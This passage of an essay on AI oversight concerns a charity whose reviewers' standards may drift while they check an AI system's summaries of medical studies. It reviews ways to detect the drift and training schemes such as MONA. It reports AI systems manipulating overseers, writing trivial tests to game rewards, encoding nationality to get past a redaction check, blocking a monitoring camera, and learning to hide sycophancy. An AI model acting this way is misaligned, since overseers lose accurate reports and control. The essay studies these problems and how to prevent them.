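Psychiatric drug trials use outside judges for similar reasons. Clinicians at a trial site may expect patients to improve, or feel pressure to enrol more of them, and either can distort the scores they give. *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder* mentions score inflation at trial sites as a known deceptive practice. Some trials therefore have off-site raters assess patients by video. According to *The use of videoconferencing with patients with psychosis*, 8 to 10 central raters could do the work of 60 to 75 local ones in a trial with 30 sites, and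 the smaller group is easier to train thoroughly. The charity wouldn't make this saving, because it would have to pay both the panel and its own reviewers.

When local raters have not drifted, they and outside raters should give similar scores. *A structured interview guide for global impressions* reports an example in which two raters at the trial sites gave 71 patients average severity scores of 4.27 and 4.17, and a blinded outside rater gave them 4.15. Among the 35 patients who returned for a second visit, the averages were 4.03 and 3.91. None of these differences was statistically significant, but similar averages can hide disagreements about individual patients.

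A panel doesn't stay unexposed for long. Members who check the system's outputs every month are working with it too, so the charity would have to replace them or consult them rarely. They may also use other AI systems with similar habits. If the whole field has drifted in the same direction, a panel from that field will confirm the new standard.

### Old and new outputs in shuffled order

Even new judges may favour outputs they know are recent. The charity can prevent this by removing the dates and mixing old outputs with new ones before the judges rate them.

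Crawford, Wood and colleagues (2019), in *Faculty Development*, did something similar with 171 reports that 13 Canadian surgeons had written about their trainees. The surgeons wrote some reports before they knew that anyone would assess them, some when they knew, and some after receiving feedback. Two of the researchers rated the quality of reports from the first two periods together, without knowing which period each came from, and their scores correlated at 0.95 and 0.97. They rated reports from the feedback period as they received them, knowing that the surgeons had been given feedback, and the correlation fell to 0.68. The average score hardly changed, so the average alone would not have revealed the problem.

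Two other raters then scored all the reports at once without knowing the period. They showed no such divergence and, like the first pair, found no improvement. Crawford and colleagues suspect that knowing about the feedback had biased the original raters. But those raters also scored the last reports separately, so their standards may have drifted apart in the meantime. Shuffling reports from all periods together before scoring, without showing raters the period, protects against both problems.

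When reviewers compare old and new outputs with the dates removed, they judge both by their current standard. If the reviewers have drifted, they will compare the outputs fairly, but by a standard they picked up from the system. They may also recognise old outputs by their style.

### Four sets of ratings

The charity can learn more by combining an unexposed panel with shuffled outputs. Suppose its reviewers approved 70 of 100 early outputs at the time and recently approved 90 of 100 late ones. The reviewers and an unexposed panel now judge all 200 in shuffled order. The table shows three possible results, with invented numbers, alongside how many outputs are actually correct.

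| What happened | Reviewers approve, early / late | Panel approves, early / late | Correct, early / late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system improved | 70 / 90 | 70 / 90 | 70 / 90 |
| The reviewers drifted | 90 / 90 | 70 / 70 | 70 / 70 |
| The outputs became more pleasing | 70 / 90 | 70 / 90 | 70 / 60 |

If the system has improved, both the reviewers and the panel prefer the late outputs. If the reviewers have drifted and the system has stayed the same, the reviewers now approve 90 of the early outputs as well, including 20 they once rejected, while the panel sees no difference between early and late outputs.

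Real results will usually be a mixture. Suppose the reviewers now approve 80 early outputs and 93 late ones, and the panel approves 70 and 78. The reviewers' approval has risen by 23 points, from the original 70 to 93. Of these, 8 points are an improvement that the panel also sees. Another 10 come from greater leniency, since the reviewers now approve 10 more of the same early outputs. The remaining 5 are extra approval that only the reviewers give to late outputs, perhaps because they have got used to the system's current style. But if each of the four figures comes from 100 independent verdicts, the margin of error on those 5 points is about 15 points either way. The charity would need several thousand verdicts to measure an effect that small.

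The calculation also works only if the panel and the reviewers started with the same standard. In this example they probably did, because the panel approves 70 early outputs, as many as the reviewers approved at the time. If it had approved only 60, it might just be stricter. In Crawford and colleagues' study, the second pair of raters gave scores about three points lower than the first pair in every period, on a scale from 9 to 45, even though the surgeons' reports had influenced neither pair's training.

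In the table, the ratings are the same whether the outputs really improved or only became more pleasing. More judges wouldn't help, because the outputs mislead the panel in the same way they mislead the reviewers. Wen and colleagues could tell that their programs had become more convincing but no more accurate only because the programming tasks had known right answers. The charity likewise needs to check whether the outputs are correct without relying on how they look to its judges.

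### Outcomes that don't depend on approval

Unlike chess players, who win or lose games, the charity has to create its own *outcome checks*. One option is for a staff member to plant errors in accurate summaries, by changing "may reduce" to "reduces" or deleting a caveat, and then mix the altered summaries with the ordinary ones. The charity then knows the right verdicts without asking its reviewers. This takes little effort, but it tests only errors that somebody has thought of.

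The charity could also have a specialist audit a random sample of approved outputs with the full study open and the justification hidden. In the third row of the table, reviewers approve 90 late outputs, but only 60 outputs are correct, so at least a third of the approved ones are wrong. An audit of 30 approved outputs would find about ten mistakes, whereas a system that had really improved could have none. At three hours per output, the audit would take 90 hours. It would still depend on the auditor's judgment, and detecting a small rise in mistakes would require a much larger sample.

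Waiting to see which claims survive later research avoids this reliance on a human judge, but it takes years. Zhang and colleagues measured only how good ideas seemed, and they say long-term field experiments are needed to find out whether such ratings predict discoveries. Checking outcomes also cannot settle how many patients are enough.

### Telling a looser standard from a new concept

None of these checks shows clearly whether a shift is recalibration or redefinition. To tell them apart, the charity needs a record of what its reviewers meant by "well-supported" before they started using the system. It could ask them to write a definition and to judge a set of borderline summaries, giving reasons. If the reviewers often mention control groups in their reasons in January but never do in June, they have probably redefined the term.

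Written definitions leave a lot out, because people discover many of their criteria only when they see outputs. Health researchers use a more structured version, one of the 11 methods compared in *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021). Patients name the five areas of life that matter most to their quality of life and divide 100 points among them, then repeat both steps later. Reviewers could likewise divide 100 points among sample size, control groups and other features. This is quick, but it can mislead. The points always add up to 100, so one feature can gain points only if others lose them. Also, someone who doesn't name a feature the second time may just have forgotten it.

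The most widely used method in this field is the *then-test*. After treatment, patients rate their present condition and then re-rate their condition before treatment. Suppose someone rated their health at 5 before treatment, and afterwards rates their present health at 8 and their earlier health at 7. The difference between the two ratings of their earlier health, 5 and 7, counts as recalibration, which leaves a real improvement of 1 point. The main weakness is that the retrospective rating depends on memory and on what patients believe should have happened. The charity can avoid most of this problem because the system's early outputs are still on file, so reviewers can look at them again rather than rely on memory.

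Structural equation models take a statistical approach. Suppose reviewers give each summary separate scores for sample size, control groups, hedging and citations. The model assumes that all four reflect one underlying quality, the reviewer's overall sense of how well-supported the summary is:

score on a feature = intercept + loading × overall support + error

The intercept shows how generous reviewers are on that feature, and the loading shows how closely the feature is tied to their overall judgment. If the intercept for citations rises between January and June, reviewers have become more generous about citations, which is recalibration. If the loading changes, citations have become more or less important. If it rises from zero to well above zero, citations have become part of the concept. Both changes count as redefinition here.

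*Response shift after coronary revascularization* describes how to test for these changes. Researchers first fit a model in which the intercepts and loadings can differ between the two dates, then one in which they are held equal. If the second model fits significantly worse, at least one intercept or loading has changed. They then free one at a time to see which improves the fit.

According to Sébille and colleagues, the method works only if most people shift in the same direction and only a minority of the features are affected. The second condition is a serious problem for a correction loop, because if the system makes reviewers equally generous on all four features, the model will count the rise as an improvement in how well the system's summaries are supported. The charity can avoid this by using anchor items, which have not changed, so a rise on all four of their features can only come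 from the reviewers.

Even then, a change in one score can have more than one explanation. Sébille and colleagues give the example of patients who report less acute pain but the same general pain. They may have got used to acute pain, or they may have taken painkillers that relieve only that kind. Similarly, if new summaries score higher for citations, reviewers may have become more lenient or the system may now cite better. Sébille and colleagues conclude that no single method is best.

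Health research also gives a rough idea of how large such shifts are. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies. At least one shift was found in 130 of them, but most had tested for many, and only 16.3% of the 4,868 effects tested showed one. The median effect was usually between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations for recalibration and rarely above 0.15 for redefinition. On the Duke scale, 0.25 standard deviations would be about 0.6 points, and detecting a shift that size would take about 100 raters with one anchor each. Redefinition would be even harder to detect. These studies followed patients, often through serious illness, so overseers' standards may well shift by different amounts.

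### Randomising exposure

Reviewers' standards may change over six months because they gain experience or their field changes its conventions, rather than because of the system. To find out, the charity could randomly assign reviewers to use the system daily, once a month or not at all. If standards change more among reviewers who use the system more, the system is probably responsible.

Trials of psychological treatments already allow this kind of comparison. *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* fits structural equation models to the treatment and control groups separately, which can show whether standards shifted only in the people who had treatment. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* reports a clinical trial of 155 patients that compared psychotherapy with antidepressants. Recalibration made patients' depression after treatment look worse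 than it was, and the recalibration was stronger in those who had psychotherapy. Such a comparison can show that one treatment changes people's standards more than another, but not whether the new standards are better.

Comparing two groups takes about four times as many people as comparing one group with its own past. With ten anchors each, the charity would need about 63 reviewers instead of 16 to detect a 0.5-point difference between the groups. Reviewers who share an office may also pass on what they have picked up from the system, which would make the groups more alike.

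A charity with a dozen reviewers could instead hide the system's verdict and justification for a random half of each reviewer's cases. If reviewers approve more summaries when they can see the verdict and justification, then seeing them raises approval. An audit of both halves would show whether the extra approvals are correct. This comparison measures only the immediate effect, because a reviewer whose standard has already moved will apply it to both halves.

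### Asking the system

These methods all study the reviewers, but some manipulation is easier to find by studying the system. If the system tailors its answers to each reviewer's opinion, hiding that opinion from it should change its answers.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tests whether a model can report this about itself. The researchers asked a model, Qwen3.6-27B, whether the writer of an anecdote had been in the wrong. They kept only anecdotes on which it gave a stable answer, then added a sentence in which the user took the opposite view and sampled five new answers. They counted a case as sycophantic if at least four answers adopted the user's view, and as non-sycophantic if at least four kept the original answer. They dropped the remaining cases, which left 1,500, half of them sycophantic. For each one, they asked the model whether its conclusion would have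 been different if the user hadn't shared an opinion.

They put this question to the assistant and also to an "observer", a role trained within the same model to describe the assistant's behaviour accurately. They measured success by the chance that a case of misbehaviour gets a higher score than a case without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Across five tests, which also covered lying and reward hacking, the observer averaged 0.907, compared with 0.776 for asking the assistant directly. Two larger models trained on the same data reached only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that the observer benefits from access to the assistant's internal workings.

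This is promising, but the researchers tested only one model, and leaving out the ambiguous cases made the task easier. They also advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because that could teach the assistant to evade the observer. For example, an assistant rewarded whenever the observer reports no sycophancy might only get better at hiding it.

The charity can check the system's account by running it several times with the reviewer's name and past comments in the prompt and several times without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses such experiments to test explanations of why a model behaves as it does. The explanations are often compelling but probably wrong in part, so the researchers rely on what happens when they edit the prompt. They count a claimed cause as real if removing or changing it shifts how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50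 percentage points, and as false if the shift is 15 points or less. A reviewer's opinion that raised approval from 10% to 40% would count as neither, but the charity would still want to know about it, so it should use enough runs to detect smaller effects.

Re-running the system takes little effort compared with months of reviewers' time, but it detects only influences that somebody thinks to remove. A system that has learned what pleases reviewers in general will give the same answer whether or not its input identifies the reviewer. Re-running it also won't detect drift in the reviewers themselves.

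### Unexposed judges who know less

One objection, from people who think that overseers are learning, is that unexposed judges may be less well informed. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* notes that patients can recalibrate because they get better at assessing their own symptoms. In that case, their new standard is more accurate.

The charity's reviewers could be in the same position. Suppose they used to reject any summary based on fewer than 60 patients. They have since learned from the system's justifications about crossover trials, which need fewer patients because each patient receives both treatments. They now approve 20 early outputs that they once rejected. A panel that knows nothing about crossover trials still rejects those 20. The reviewers therefore approve 90 early outputs and the panel approves 70, just as if the reviewers had drifted.

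The charity can partly address this by testing both groups on questions with known answers and excluding judges who lack the necessary background. If a gap remains, it can ask the reviewers for their reasons and give the panel the same information from an independent source, such as a statistics textbook. If the panel then approves the 20 outputs too, the reviewers had probably learned something. If the panel approves them only after reading the system's own justifications, the evidence of learning is much weaker, because incorrect justifications might be just as persuasive as correct ones.

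The charity can also audit the 20 disputed outputs. If 18 are correct, the panel was missing something, and if only 3 are, the reviewers have probably drifted. This takes far less work than auditing all 200, but it won't find mistakes that both groups make. The audit also works only where there is a fact to check. If the two groups know the same facts and still disagree about how many patients are enough, their ratings show that they have different standards, but not which standard the system should meet.

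## Which standard the AI should answer to, and how to remove the incentive to shift it

Suppose the charity learns from these checks that its reviewers now approve summaries they would have rejected in January. It still has to decide whether to train the system on the January standard or the new one. An audit can help it choose only where the two standards differ on a matter of fact.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single course of action is best by every standard the person could come to hold. They compare eight objectives for such cases, each with its own rule for whose ratings count.

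### Eight objectives tested on the reviewers

In this invented example, the system does one of three things for a year. It can report its verdicts plainly, which does not change the reviewers' standard. It can keep explaining that lowering blood pressure is different from preventing strokes, and after six months the reviewers adopt the distinction. Or it can keep describing small studies as adequate, and after six months the reviewers become lenient. The table shows the percentage of its verdicts that reviewers would approve in a half-year under each standard.

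| What the system does | By the January standard | By the standard after the lesson | By the lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports plainly | 70 | 65 | 75 |
| Teaches the distinction | 60 | 85 | 65 |
| Defends small studies | 60 | 50 | 95 |

The charity presumably wants the lesson and not the leniency.

*Real-time reward* scores each half-year by the standard reviewers hold at the time. Plain reporting earns 70 + 70 = 140, the lesson 60 + 85 = 145, and defending small studies 60 + 95 = 155. The system therefore defends small studies, which makes the reviewers lenient, much as Bob's AI turned him into a conspiracy theorist.

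*Final reward* scores the whole year by the standard reviewers end up with, because people often judge better in hindsight. This makes the problem worse. Defending small studies now scores 190, compared with 170 for the lesson, because the reviewers' early objections no longer count. Under this objective, the AI gains by manipulating Bob even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary chatbot training resembles this objective, since people rate a response after reading it.

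*Initial reward* uses the January standard throughout. Plain reporting earns 140 and the other two options earn 120 each, so the system avoids the leniency but also withholds the lesson. As in the cases of Bob and Derek, this objective can also lock in a bad standard or push people into a life they will dislike.

*Myopic reward* excludes everything after the current step. The system again reports plainly, because doing so gives it 70 rather than 60 in every half-year. But it would still use any influence that raised its reward in the current step.

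*Natural shifts reward* uses the standards that reviewers would have held at each point without the system. If they would have kept the January standard, this is the same as initial reward. But if they were going to learn about blood pressure on a summer course anyway, plain reporting earns 70 + 65 = 135, the lesson 60 + 85 = 145, and defending small studies 60 + 50 = 110, so the system teaches. The objective forgoes improvements that people would not have reached by themselves. It also permits some unwanted influence. Without the AI, Derek would still have longed to be a poet, so the AI still earns more by pushing him into poetry.

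*Constrained real-time reward* prevents that. It uses people's current ratings, but allows only policies under which their standards develop exactly as they would have without the system. This protects Derek, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

*Privileged reward* uses one standard that the designers consider correct. If the charity chooses the standard after the lesson, teaching earns 170, plain reporting 130 and defending small studies 100. This works well, but only because the charity already knew which standard was correct. One well-known proposal of this kind uses what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which may be a standard that nobody ever holds.

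Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, *ParetoUD*, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person could come to hold. Among those policies, it picks one that no alternative improves on by one standard without doing worse by another. If plain reporting counts as doing nothing, the lesson fails by the January standard, because it earns 120 and plain reporting earns 140. Even if the January reviewers had no objection, the lesson would fail by the lenient standard, where it earns 130 and plain reporting earns 150. A standard that reviewers would hold only if the system had misled them can therefore rule out a useful lesson.

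None of the eight objectives favours the lesson for the right reason using the ratings alone. Real-time and final reward favour the leniency. Initial, myopic and constrained reward and ParetoUD lose the lesson, though constrained reward keeps it if the reviewers would have learned it anyway. The other two need more information, one about what would have happened without the system and the other about which standard is right. This matches Carroll and colleagues' conclusion that every objective they consider either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

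If lenient reviewers approved only 80% of the verdicts defending small studies, real-time and final reward would both favour the lesson, but designers have no guarantee of this. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

### Judging a change by how it happened

Another approach is to ask how a standard changed instead of which version is better. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Her essays, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, start from the premises that human values are malleable, that only some changes are problematic, and that AI systems can increasingly affect them. She focuses on the process because people whose values have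 changed will judge the change differently.

Ammann compares someone who comes to love jazz by deliberately listening to it for weeks with someone who joins a jazz-worshipping cult that uses drugs and coercion to make them love it. Both end up with the same taste, but most people would object only to what the cult did. Ammann suggests that the difference lies in how far people direct the change themselves, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Someone who becomes a jazz fan because a recommender system kept showing them jazz videos falls somewhere in between.

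The blood-pressure lesson does fairly well on this test. The reviewers could open the studies, see the distinction and reject it if it made no sense. A slow slide towards accepting small studies does badly, because reviewers who don't notice their standard moving can't stop it. The charity could give them more control by showing them how their verdicts on old summaries have changed and asking whether they endorse the new ones. But their endorsement would not be conclusive, since Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his new opinions too.

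A good process can also have a bad result. A reviewer might freely choose to study the system's arguments and still come away with a false belief, while a colleague might adopt a better standard without noticing. Ammann presents self-direction as a starting point, not a complete account, and accepts that a rule based on legitimacy would forbid some changes people would have welcomed. There is also no obvious way to measure legitimacy numerically so that developers could use it in training.

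### What would have happened without the system

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with what would happen without the system, and this comparison is easier to quantify. In 2022, some of the same researchers proposed estimating and penalising the shifts that recommender systems induce.

Suppose the charity's reviewers required 60 patients in January and 50 in December, while similar reviewers who never used the system lowered their requirement from 60 to 56. The system then accounts for about 6 of the 10-patient drop, and a penalty should apply only to those 6.

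This depends on what "without the system" means. The reviewers might have worked unaided and kept their requirement at 60, in which case the system lowered it by 10 patients. Or the charity might have bought a competitor's system and the reviewers would have ended up at 45, in which case the current system kept the requirement 5 patients higher. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the first calls for a penalty and the second arguably doesn't.

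As with an unexposed panel, people who have never used the system may have drifted with the rest of their field, which would hide the system's influence. For a chatbot, inaction is hard to define, since refusing to answer someone who asks for advice also affects them. Carroll and colleagues recommend more caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. Even a well-defined baseline only shows what would have happened otherwise, which may have been worse.

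### Shorter horizons and approval in advance

Since choosing a standard is so difficult, some researchers try to remove the system's incentive to change it. The simplest way is to shorten the optimisation horizon, but the system is still rewarded for flattery and for leaving out caveats, and it can no longer pursue good plans that take time.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some long-term planning. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

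reward now + expected later rewards.

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + overseer's approval now.

The overseer bases the approval on how useful they expect the action to be later, without seeing what it leads to. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but training rewards only plans whose point the overseer can see beforehand.

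This could save the blood-pressure lesson. The January reviewers approved only 60% of the verdicts that taught it, but if they can see that the distinction will be useful, they can give the lesson extra approval in advance. They have no such reason to approve arguments for small studies, as long as they recognise how those arguments would change their standard.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which poor code could pass. The model earned a high reward but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, it earned less reward during training but did better on the held-back tests, although it got the same feedback at each step.

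In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based only on the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For example, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

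In the last setting, an agent had to push one box into a hole on a simple grid monitored by a camera. It could earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the published data for a neural-network version, in which the agent cheated 91.5% of the time by the end of ordinary training and never cheated by the end of training with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon in a simpler version of the grid. Longer horizons made cheating more likely, but the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well when the approval was less accurate, so choosing a horizon is harder for developers with poor overseers.

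MONA does not prevent manipulation within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't fix sycophancy, and the system still has an incentive to make the overseer overrate its current action. Longer steps also leave more opportunity for manipulation. If the charity treated a month of justifications as one step, the system would have many chances to influence the reviewers during that month.

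The protection also requires approval that does not depend on outcomes. In a variation on the loan experiment, a separate, frozen model decided each application from the summary, and the result served as the approval. The frozen model could not learn to cooperate, but the model in training soon found a tone that led the frozen model to use nationality anyway. By analogy, the charity should not reward justifications according to how many summaries reviewers later approve.

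This remedy conflicts with a proposal to reduce sycophancy by showing overseers the simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it. Rating in hindsight makes it easier to see that flattering advice was bad, but it also rewards a system for steering the consequences. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to have overseers rate with foresight, and would leave sycophancy to other methods.

Their main drawback is that overseers won't reward good ideas they don't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, both for this reason and because the risks from those systems were limited.

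Heath also found that the agent performed much worse when the approval came from a learned model instead of a perfect overseer. In the best run with a learned model, the agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. This was a small pilot, with 1,536 training steps instead of roughly a million, so the agent may have needed more training. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn to cheat at it.

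### Giving no credit for changes in the person

Developers could also keep a long horizon and exclude one source of reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Political opinions are one example, and the reviewers' standard is plausibly another. Their objective gives a system credit for what its action achieves, except for whatever it achieves by changing the delicate part:

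score of an action = reward, given the action's other effects and the person as they would have been under a default action

If plain reporting is the default, the system gets no credit for the reviewers' new leniency. Defending small studies would earn 60 in both halves of the year, even if the reviewers ended up approving 95.

In a toy example, an agent earns 10 for reaching an ice cream quickly and 1 for reaching it by a detour. A person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the detour, because it calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path. But if the person falls into the river by accident, this agent takes the short path. A system with this kind of objective could likewise adapt to reviewers who had changed their standard for their own reasons, unlike a system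 tied to the January standard.

Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. They tried setting the default by simulating the users under random recommendations, by using a simple rule for how preferences develop, and by holding preferences fixed. All three methods slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time.

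None of them stopped the drift. Accurate recommendations repeatedly showed users the same topics, which strengthened their interest even though the system gained nothing by it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method protects people only if their preferences are *stable*, meaning that a system with no incentive to change them is unlikely to do harm by accident. The experiments with faces and moving dots suggest that exposure alone can shift people's judgments, so the charity's reviewers may not be stable enough. For them, this objective would address manipulation but leave much of the drift.

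Developers also have to know how people would have responded to the default. Experiments alone can't establish this over more than one step, so developers need a good simulation or further assumptions. For a charity with a dozen reviewers, either would be largely guesswork.

### Putting the standard out of the system's reach

A related remedy is to use a standard that the system can discover but not change. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a goal in an envelope. If the system must follow a goal sealed in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence that goal. If it must follow whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. But if it must follow what the envelope *would have* contained in an hour had nobody switched the system on, it has no reason to tamper, because tampering reveals nothing about what people would otherwise have written.

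The researchers tested this on the program that had to ask a parent about its career. The counterfactual version had to follow the answer it would have got by going straight to the mother. When each parent was equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, the ordinary program asked the father, who was closer, for an expected score of 5.2. By the mother's standard, its behaviour was worth only 2.45. The counterfactual program walked further to ask the mother and earned 5.0. This is a clear improvement if the mother is right, which the researchers had assumed. The method protects the chosen source from influence but does not show that it is the right one.

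The charity could approximate this by training the system on verdicts from people who read the studies without seeing its output. The system would gain nothing by making its everyday reviewers lenient. But it would also ignore those reviewers when they learned something from it, and they could no longer correct its standard as they went along. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. They suggest looking for learning processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to modify.

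One compromise would be to keep the standard unchanged for six months, then let people revise it if they give written reasons that they can check against outside sources. The system would have less opportunity to influence the standard between revisions, and a mistake in it would last months rather than years. At least some of the people who approve each revision should come from outside the correction loop, in case the system has already influenced the others.

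### Separating trainers from judges

The charity could also use one group's verdicts to train the system and have a different group decide whether to release each new version. Training would then not directly reward the system for pleasing the group that decides on release. OpenAI's GPT-4o update lacked this separation, since thumbs-up ratings counted both in training and in the user trial.

There seems to be no direct test of this arrangement in a correction loop. In *decoupled approval*, a related proposal that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe, overseers rate a different action from the one the system carries out, so the system's action can't corrupt its own rating. Another proposal moves each system to a new group of users at every step, so that the system is less likely to benefit from changes it caused. In the recommender simulation, this reduced drift at first but eventually led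 to more. Rotating the charity's reviewers might also work less well than hoped, because if they all use the same system, it has already shifted each new reviewer's standard.

Separation also fails if the same omitted caveats mislead both groups. The judges' scores become a kind of reward once the charity uses them to choose between versions. Suppose it tests 20 equally accurate versions whose scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points because some are more pleasing. On average, the highest-scoring version will be about 5.6 points above the mean without being any more accurate. The charity can limit this by testing fewer versions, or by keeping a third group for a final check whose results it never uses to choose a version.

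The arrangement needs more qualified people, and it can hold back real improvements if the judges don't know what the trainers have learned, as with crossover trials. Briefing the judges before each release would take some of the time the system was supposed to save.
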